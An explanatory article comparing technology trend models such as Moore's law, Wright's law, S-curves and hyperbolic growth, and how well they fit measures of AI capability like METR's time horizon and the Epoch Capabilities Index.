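# Which technology trend models best fit the growth of AI capabilities

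## Trend curves and measures of AI capability

Technology trend models are simple curves that forecasters fit to a technology's past cost or performance and then extend into the future. The best known is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a computer chip. In its generalised form, a technology's cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, who studied airplane manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. Other forecasters use S-curves, which rise fast and then level off, or curves that rise faster than any constant percentage rate. Forecasters now apply all of these to artificial intelligence.

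Extending a trend requires choosing both the shape of the curve and the quantity on the horizontal axis. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several such laws on 62 technologies and pointed out that they forecast different things. Moore's law gives the cost at a given date, while Wright's law gives the cost at a given cumulative production. The choice also implies a view about what causes progress. If Moore's law is right, progress comes with time regardless of what anyone does, whereas if Wright's law is right and people learn to make things cheaply by making them, a slump in production slows progress and a subsidy speeds it up.

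For AI, the horizontal axis might show the date, the money spent on research, or the computation used to train a model. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and new algorithms need only a third as much for the same performance, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

### Four curves

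| Curve | Formula | Where it looks straight | Doubling (or halving) time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a·exp(bt) | log of y against time | constant |
| Power law | y = a·x^(-b) | log of y against log of x | depends on how fast x grows |
| Logistic (S-curve) | y = K / (1 + exp(-k(t - t₀))) | log of y/(K - y) against time | lengthens |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(T - t)^q | log of y against log of the time left, T - t | shrinks to zero at date T |

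In the exponential, a is the starting value and b is the growth rate. The curve gets steeper over time on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same number. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). A quantity growing 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one growing 41% a year doubles in about two. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use the same conversion in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to equate a doubling time of 218 days with growth of 3.2 times a year.

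They also give an example of which errors matter in an exponential forecast. In it, the target is eight doublings away and each doubling takes 218 days, so the forecaster expects to reach it in 4.8 years. If the starting value was really half of what the forecaster thought, reaching the target would take one more doubling, or about seven months longer, but if the doubling time was really twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

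Wright's law is a power law with a negative exponent, -b, where x is cumulative production and y is unit cost. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), and *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as 1 - 2^(-b). The learning rate is 20% when b is 0.32, 29% when b is 0.5, and 50% when b is 1. Solving for b gives b = -log₂(1 - learning rate), so a learning rate of 10% means b is 0.15. A quantity that rises with x, such as ability plotted against computation, has a positive exponent.

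If cost follows a power law in cumulative production, how fast it falls over time depends on how fast cumulative production grows. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts cost by the same percentage as going from one million to two million, but the second doubling takes a thousand times as many new units. If an industry makes the same number of units every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and the yearly savings shrink. If cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, and cost falls exponentially over time too. With a learning rate of 20% and a total that doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. Under exponential growth, data on cost and production cannot distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) call this observational equivalence in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

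The logistic curve has a ceiling, K. Its proportional growth rate starts at k and falls as the curve's value, y, rises, following the formula k·(1 - y/K). At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 90% of its original rate. At half the ceiling, it reaches its inflection point and stops getting steeper on linear axes. On a logarithmic vertical axis, it starts out nearly straight and gradually flattens.

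In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is q/(T - t), which rises without limit as the date T approaches. With q = 1, the quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. Eight years before T, a doubling takes four years, the next takes two, the one after that takes one, and infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve bends upward and becomes vertical at T. A physical quantity cannot become infinite, so any physical trend has to depart from the curve before T. A double exponential, y = a·exp(b·exp(ct)), is also superexponential because its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it stays finite at every date.

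Early in a trend, most of these curves are hard to tell apart. An exponential climbs from 1% to 10% of a given level in 3.3 doubling times, while a logistic curve with the same initial doubling time and its ceiling at that level takes 3.5. Noise in real data easily hides a gap of that size. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when all the data come from the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

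A close fit to past data is therefore only weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Hindcasting tests a forecasting method by fitting it to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Nagy and colleagues did this from many starting years and measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half the true cost.

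When a technology's own record is short, forecasters also use the records of other technologies. The past cases used to predict a new one are called a reference class. Nagy and colleagues treated every technology in their data as a draw from one large family, so they could use the forecast errors on all of them to estimate how far off a forecast for any single one might be.

### Why a percentage score cannot keep growing

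Trend curves for solar panels or computer chips can plot dollars per watt or operations per second, but AI ability has no such natural unit. Developers mostly report the percentage a model gets right on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score can double from 20% to 40% and again to 80%, but it can't double again because the maximum is 100%.

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve however the underlying ability grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how a score stays near 0% while the benchmark is too hard, rises roughly in line with ability for a while, and flattens near 100% once the benchmark is too easy. At either end, the benchmark cannot distinguish between models of different ability. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems,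 although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. So a score that levels off is weak evidence that AI capabilities are levelling off.

Converting the score into odds removes the ceiling, because odds can grow without limit. A 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1, and a 99% rate means odds of 99 to 1. In a study of robots that handle objects, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) treats the odds of success as the ratio of the robot's capability to the difficulty of the test. Doubling the capability then raises an expected score of 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to 95%. Doubling it again raises the 95% only to 97%. Steady exponential growth in capability, defined this way, would therefore look like a stall when measured as a percentage near the ceiling.

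The two main open-ended measures of AI ability both rest on this idea. They differ in where the difficulty of a task comes from.

### The 50% time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

For the original version, Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. They had to estimate the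 lengths of about twenty tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic regression on the logarithm of human task time:

p = σ(β·(log h - log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z))

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Real slopes seem to be close to 1, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

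An AI's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

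Tasks can be arbitrarily long, so the time horizon has no upper limit and an exponential trend is possible. But METR has a finite set of tasks, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. It needs no human timings, because it infers difficulty from the AI models' own scores. The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, is:

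expected score = σ(α·(C - D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

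A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. This works because some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks. Their scores help to fix the difference in difficulty between those benchmarks, which links older models tested only on the easy ones to newer models tested only on the hard ones. The version that Ho and colleagues published used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit doesn't use release dates or computation figures, so it does not assume any trend over time. It does assume that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not strictly true.

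The fit does not determine the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty does not change any predicted score, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the index has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so it is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Saying that it is 16% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless, because a different zero would give a different percentage.

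On any one benchmark, each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, so the index behaves like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. As long as that relation holds, a straight line on an ECI chart corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and a line that curves upward corresponds to superexponential growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly notes that an exponential fitted to the logarithm of the horizon is a double exponential in hours.

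## How Moore's law and Wright's law performed on past technologies

AI capability scores cover only a few years, whereas some older technologies have decades of cost records. Forecasters can use those records to check how well each law would have predicted costs. When Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013, Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Later work explained why the two performed so similarly and estimated how far off such forecasts tend to be.

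### Six formulas on 62 technologies

For each technology, the database gave the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and the number of units produced, year by year, for between 10 and 39 years. Most of the technologies were chemicals, hardware or ways of producing energy. To qualify, a technology needed at least ten years of both figures without a gap. The researchers compared six formulas that others had proposed:

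| Formula | What cost depends on | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | date | log y = a·t + c |
| Wright | cumulative production | log y = a·log x + c |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year | log y = a·log(x - q) + c |
| Goddard | annual production | log y = a·log q + c |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual production and earlier cumulative production | log y = a·log q + d·log(x - q) + c |
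| Nordhaus | date and cumulative production | log y = a·t + d·log x + c |

Here y is unit cost, t is the year, q is that year's production, x is cumulative production including that year, and the other letters are constants to fit. Goddard's formula attributes all progress to economies of scale, so cost depends only on that year's production. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula allows for both scale and past experience. None of the six formulas is an S-curve or a hyperbola, so the comparison doesn't test either.

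The researchers tested each formula by hindcasting, with least-squares fits and errors measured as differences in logarithms. Leaving out the Nordhaus formula, this gave 37,745 errors, and the researchers described how they grew with a simple equation:

√|error| = α + β·τ

where τ is the number of years ahead. For the five remaining formulas, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. With logarithms to base 10 and values in the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly three after twenty. (The paper's headline figure of 2.5% a year refers to β, the growth of the square root, so it understates how fast the forecasts themselves go wrong.) Individual technologies could do worse. A Moore's law forecast for electricity from home solar panels, with data up to 2009, gave 2 cents per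 kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error stretching from 0.4 to 11 cents.

Wright's law did better than Moore's law mainly at long horizons, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula was significantly worse than the others at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual production does not. But it wasn't much worse, so economies of scale probably account for a good part of what looks like learning. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula grew faster than those of Wright's law, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise. The Nordhaus formula had the same problem more severely. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was left out of the ranking.

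Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The easiest technologies to forecast included beer, sodium and aluminium, whose costs fell by no more than a few percent a year. Any reasonable formula does well when there is little change to predict, so a good average score across many technologies is weaker evidence of how well the formulas forecast fast-changing ones.

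### Why the two laws are so hard to tell apart

Moore's law and Wright's law imply different causes of progress, so it is surprising that their forecasts were about equally good. The reason is that the two laws are observationally equivalent when production grows exponentially, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. Start with Wright's law, where B is a constant and b is the exponent that sets the learning rate:

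y = B·x^(-b)

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially from a starting value A at rate g:

x = A·exp(g·t)

Substituting for x gives:

y = B·A^(-b)·exp(-b·g·t)

If a technology follows Wright's law with exponent b and its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost falls exponentially at rate m = b·g, as in Moore's law. This relation is known as Sahal's identity. Conversely, if cost falls exponentially for any reason while production grows exponentially, a plot of log cost against log cumulative production will be a straight line with slope -m/g, and the technology will appear to follow Wright's law.

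With a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. If cumulative production grows 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year, since 1.3^(-0.32) is 0.92. Fitting Moore's law to the same costs also gives 8%. If growth in cumulative production then drops to 15% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only about 4% a year, since 1.15^(-0.32) is 0.96, while Moore's law still predicts 8%. Ten years after the slowdown, a product that cost $100 when it began would cost about $64 according to Wright's law and $43 according to Moore's law.

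Real data would show this gap more slowly, because cumulative production responds gradually to changes in annual production. If growth in annual production drops overnight from 30% to 15%, the cumulative total still grows by about 26% in the first year and 20% in the fifth. Adding up the years also smooths out fluctuations, so even an industry with booms and slumps can have a cumulative total that looks like a smooth exponential. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production grows by about 10% a year with random fluctuations, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much. In their data on magnesium, where annual production was very volatile, the fluctuations were two thirds smaller for cumulative production than for annual production.

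To test Sahal's identity, Nagy and colleagues estimated b, g and m separately for each technology, and b came out close to m/g in most cases. Lafond and colleagues repeated the test with a different statistical model. Some of their estimates, converted to yearly percentages, are:

| Technology | Growth in cumulative production | Learning rate | Fall in cost implied by b·g | Measured fall in cost |
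|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 83% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The match is worst for wind turbines, whose production growth was very uneven. Milk, which is measured by performance instead of cost, has by far the highest learning rate in the table. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, and dividing even a slow improvement by that growth rate gives a very large b, so the figure is not good evidence that dairy farmers learn faster from experience than chipmakers. Lafond and colleagues add that their method of estimating production before the records began makes b larger for products like this. When production grows steadily, a fitted learning rate may only be the ratio of the rate of improvement to the rate of production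 growth.

To tell the two laws apart, and so separate the effect of time from that of effort, researchers need technologies whose production sped up or slowed down sharply. Nagy and colleagues note that their database does not contain enough of them.

### Progress as a random walk

A trend line fitted by least squares runs through the middle of the data, so it can miss the most recent cost by a wide margin. The solar forecast above has this problem. Solar prices had risen in the years before 2009, and the forecast for the very next year drops abruptly back to the old trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead. In their model, the logarithm of cost takes one step a year:

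log y(t) = log y(t-1) - m + n(t)

Here m is the average yearly improvement and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The model is a random walk with drift. After a bad year, cost continues to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level rather than returning to the old trend line, and the shocks add up over time.

A forecaster who estimates m from N yearly changes and looks τ years ahead can expect an average squared error of:

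K²·(τ + τ²/N)

The τ inside the brackets comes from unpredictable future shocks. The τ²/N comes from error in estimating m, the yearly rate, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the record, and in longer forecasts the uncertainty about the rate is larger. For a technology whose yearly changes typically differ from the average by about 10%, a record of five yearly changes gives one standard deviation of forecast error as a factor of about 1.4 at five years and 2.7 at twenty. With 33 yearly changes, the factor at twenty years is about 1.8.

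Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They estimated m from only five yearly changes at a time, which let them make more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain this if 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. But they chose 63% because it matched the errors, and the average of the estimates for individual technologies was only about 25%. The width of their forecast ranges therefore depends partly on a number tuned to the same data.

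They also found that forecasts kept improving as they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried in their main test. If rates of improvement had drifted a lot, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond eleven years, progress seemed slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had long enough records to test this.

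The rates of improvement varied widely. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year and that of transistors by 39%, compared with 10% for solar modules, 4% for Danish wind turbines and 2% for aluminium. At those rates, the cost of sequencing halves in about ten months, while the cost of aluminium takes more than thirty years. Knowing only that a technology improves exponentially therefore does little to predict how much it will improve in a decade. Why the rates differ is a separate problem, which matters most for new technologies with no track record.

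Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the sample, K rose by about 0.76 for every increase of 1 in m. The error range for a slowly improving chemical process would therefore be too narrow for a technology that improves as fast as transistors.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the model predicted that prices would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, to less than a fifth of that level by 2030. But it gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The model uses no information about solar manufacturing, so this probability is based only on past fluctuations in solar prices and on how forecast errors grew for other technologies.

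### Forecast ranges for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues extended this approach to experience curves. In their version, the yearly change in log cost is -b times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They estimated b from five yearly changes, as before, and tested the forecasts on 51 technologies.

The hindcasts for Wright's law used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, while those for Moore's law used only past costs. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. This agrees with the result of Nagy and colleagues, but an earlier test by Alberth in 2008 had found experience curves far more accurate. Alberth measured the forecasting distance in doublings of production, while Lafond and colleagues measured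 it in years.

There is little reason to prefer Wright's law to Moore's law for forecasting cost at a future date. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, which brings its own errors. To predict solar prices, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate of about 37% a year, which was faster than most experts expected. Wright's law is more useful when someone can choose how much to produce and wants to know how that will affect cost. This use requires production to cause costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link isn't established. The relation could also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

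Their formula for the size of the errors shows another difficulty. The part of the squared error that comes from estimating b is proportional to:

(τ²/N)·r₁²/(s² + r₀²)

In this expression, r₀ is the past growth rate of cumulative production, s is how much that rate fluctuated, and r₁ is the future growth rate. If growth has been steady and continues at the same rate, the fraction is 1 and the error is the same as for Moore's law. Larger past fluctuations reduce the error because they make b easier to estimate. If future growth is twice as fast as past growth, this part of the squared error quadruples. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore least certain when production accelerates after a long period of steady growth, which is also when they would differ most from forecasts from Moore's law.

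### Later tests

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from both laws with experts' forecasts. It tested forecasts from various past years against actual 2019 costs for six technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, lists these as nuclear power, onshore and offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts', and the models' ranges contained the actual costs more often. But in nearly every case, both the models and the experts predicted less progress than occurred.

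Six energy technologies are too few to show that trend forecasts are generally too cautious, especially since Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction at long horizons. Experts have also erred in both directions. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that most energy system models have overestimated the cost of renewables. Their own forecasts use statistical methods that had been tested by hindcasting on more than 50 technologies.

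Learning rates can also change partway through a record. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) estimates an experience curve for space launches and finds that, since about 2010, each doubling of the cumulative payload sent to orbit has come with a larger percentage fall in costs than before. If payload to orbit keeps growing at its average rate since then, about 13% a year, the paper projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 to $300 by 2040. A forecaster who fitted the curve in 2009 would have used a lower learning rate and predicted a smaller fall in costs, even with a perfect forecast of the payload.

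### What the datasets leave out

These databases are not random samples of technologies. Nagy and colleagues included whatever they could find, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" because their data came mostly from published experience curves. Researchers are more likely to draw these for products that are getting cheaper. Much of the chemical data comes from a single 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The requirement of ten years of unbroken records also excludes any technology that its makers abandoned early.

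Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. A few of the 13 may have been improving too slowly or erratically for the test to detect. But they applied the test to each technology's full record, and a forecaster halfway through that record could not have known which technologies would pass. If some of the dropped technologies improved at first and then stalled, the hindcasts left out the cases in which extrapolation would have failed worst.

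Repeating the analysis on random halves of the sample barely changed the pattern of errors, so the result doesn't depend on a few technologies. This check can't show whether the result would hold for technologies outside the database.

Costs sometimes stay flat or rise. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity and solar modules both appeared in the 1950s, but nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over a period in which solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) describes nuclear power as a case of negative learning, in which costs rise as the world builds more reactors. The evidence for steady exponential improvement is therefore strongest for technologies already known to be improving, and is a weaker guide to whether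 a new one will improve at all.

Both laws were also tested mostly on industries that kept expanding, so their good record is little evidence of what happens when investment shrinks. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with growing production, and annual output rarely fell by much in the database of Nagy and colleagues.

Most of the records also measure cost, while forecasts about AI are usually about what it can do. One record tracks the unit cost of television sets, for example, but ignores how much better the sets became. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee et al., 2016) studied performance directly in 28 areas of technology. Performance rose roughly exponentially with time and was only weakly related to the number of patents. The paper concluded that Moore's law is the more fundamental of the two and that Wright's law is mostly a "shadow" of it, except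 perhaps for a single design made in a single factory. Because the paper measured effort by patents rather than units produced, this doesn't directly contradict the cost data, where Wright's law did slightly better. The results do suggest that exponential trends are not limited to costs.

The records are also short, with at most 39 years of data on any technology, so the comparison of the six formulas could easily have missed a gradual change in the growth rate. Nagy and colleagues cite research that found faster-than-exponential improvement in information technology over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short ones. Farmer and Lafond put the limit for computers at roughly 50 years.

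## The view that AI improves exponentially with calendar time

The simplest forecast for AI is an exponential in time, as in the generalised Moore's law. A forecaster needs only the release dates and abilities of past models, and doesn't have to predict how much money or computation developers will use. In hindcasts on older technologies, this kind of extrapolation worked nearly as well as any other formula. The main evidence that it suits AI comes from METR's time horizons, which cover models released since 2019.

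### The study of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models, those among the most capable when they came out. They range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to o3, which METR added in April 2025, a month after first publishing its results.

The tasks were 66 single steps of software work that take people one to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The researchers wrote the shortest tasks so that they could measure models from before 2023. People made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI models. In a linear fit, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate (R² of about 0.8).

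The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. The slope implied that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings in about six years.

METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, so it can't match a time horizon that starts at seconds and later grows by an hour within months. In a hyperbola, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and those models showed little sign of that. But most of the evidence that growth was speeding up came after the period this comparison covered.

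The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by less than two years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled testers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert and distort the slope.

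In their own checks, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. When they left out the shortest tasks and used only models from 2023 to 2025, the trend roughly matched the one since 2019, although it was about 20% faster. They also scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the AI works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both.

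Horizons also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source software projects, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks using models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the human times for the easier SWE-bench problems may be too low, because they are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code.

The straight line is more impressive because the models improved in different ways. GPT-2 could only continue a text, while later models used tools and corrected their own mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. A single line would have fitted six years of models poorly if each new method had brought its own growth rate. METR has since found similar exponential trends in fields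 outside software, though the level of capability differs between fields.

### The trend up to November 2026

In January, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human timings for only five of these and estimated the rest. It then measured 14 of the models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the recent part of the line became steeper:

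| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter without any new models, so a change of that size between two versions of the data is weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

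New models soon exceeded forecasts based on the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in mid-January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

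The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so few tasks remained to measure the limit of its abilities. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, the old tasks could no longer show whether the trend was continuing.

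METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the work-week figure is less certain than the early figures.

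Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours in November 2026. The horizon in these results was about a work week, or 40 hours, so the original trend was too low by roughly a factor of three after 19 months. Kwa and colleagues also projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the November pace, it would do so around mid-2027.

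### Tasks that need judgment

The exponential trend comes from tasks that a computer can score. For the November update, METR added tasks for which success is harder to define. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. The tasks are still too few, and the ratings too coarse, to show whether this kind of ability grows exponentially.

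Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend is also a poor guide to ordinary work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons on this work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than METR's trend implies for the same models. Faisal puts them at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026.

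Lower performance on real work is compatible with the exponential view, since Kwa and colleagues had already found lower success on messy tasks. Slower growth on real work would be a bigger problem, because they had found similar growth on messy and tidy tasks. But Naam's evidence on growth covers only four months, and he had to infer the models' METR horizons from their ECI scores. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can do any week of office work, but a weaker reason to reject exponential growth.

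### Why progress might follow the calendar

AI models improve because of researchers, computation and money rather than time itself, and none of these inputs has stayed constant. The usual defence of a calendar trend is that opposing changes roughly cancel out. Each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easier ideas, but investment grows and better tools let each researcher do more.

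Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes 50% more research effort than the one before. With constant effort, each doubling would also take 50% longer, and progress would slow down. But if total effort doubles every year, the two effects settle into balance, and the number of doublings per year, n, satisfies:

1.5^n = 2

This gives n = 1.7, or one doubling every seven months. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that the doubling time can stay constant even as ideas get harder to find, as long as effort and the difficulty of each new doubling each grow by a constant percentage.

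By the same equation, the doubling time falls to three and a half months if effort quadruples every year instead of doubling, or if effort still doubles every year but each doubling of the horizon takes only 22% more effort than the last. If effort stops growing, the doubling time keeps getting longer. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, warns of this last case, because scaling up computation at the current pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

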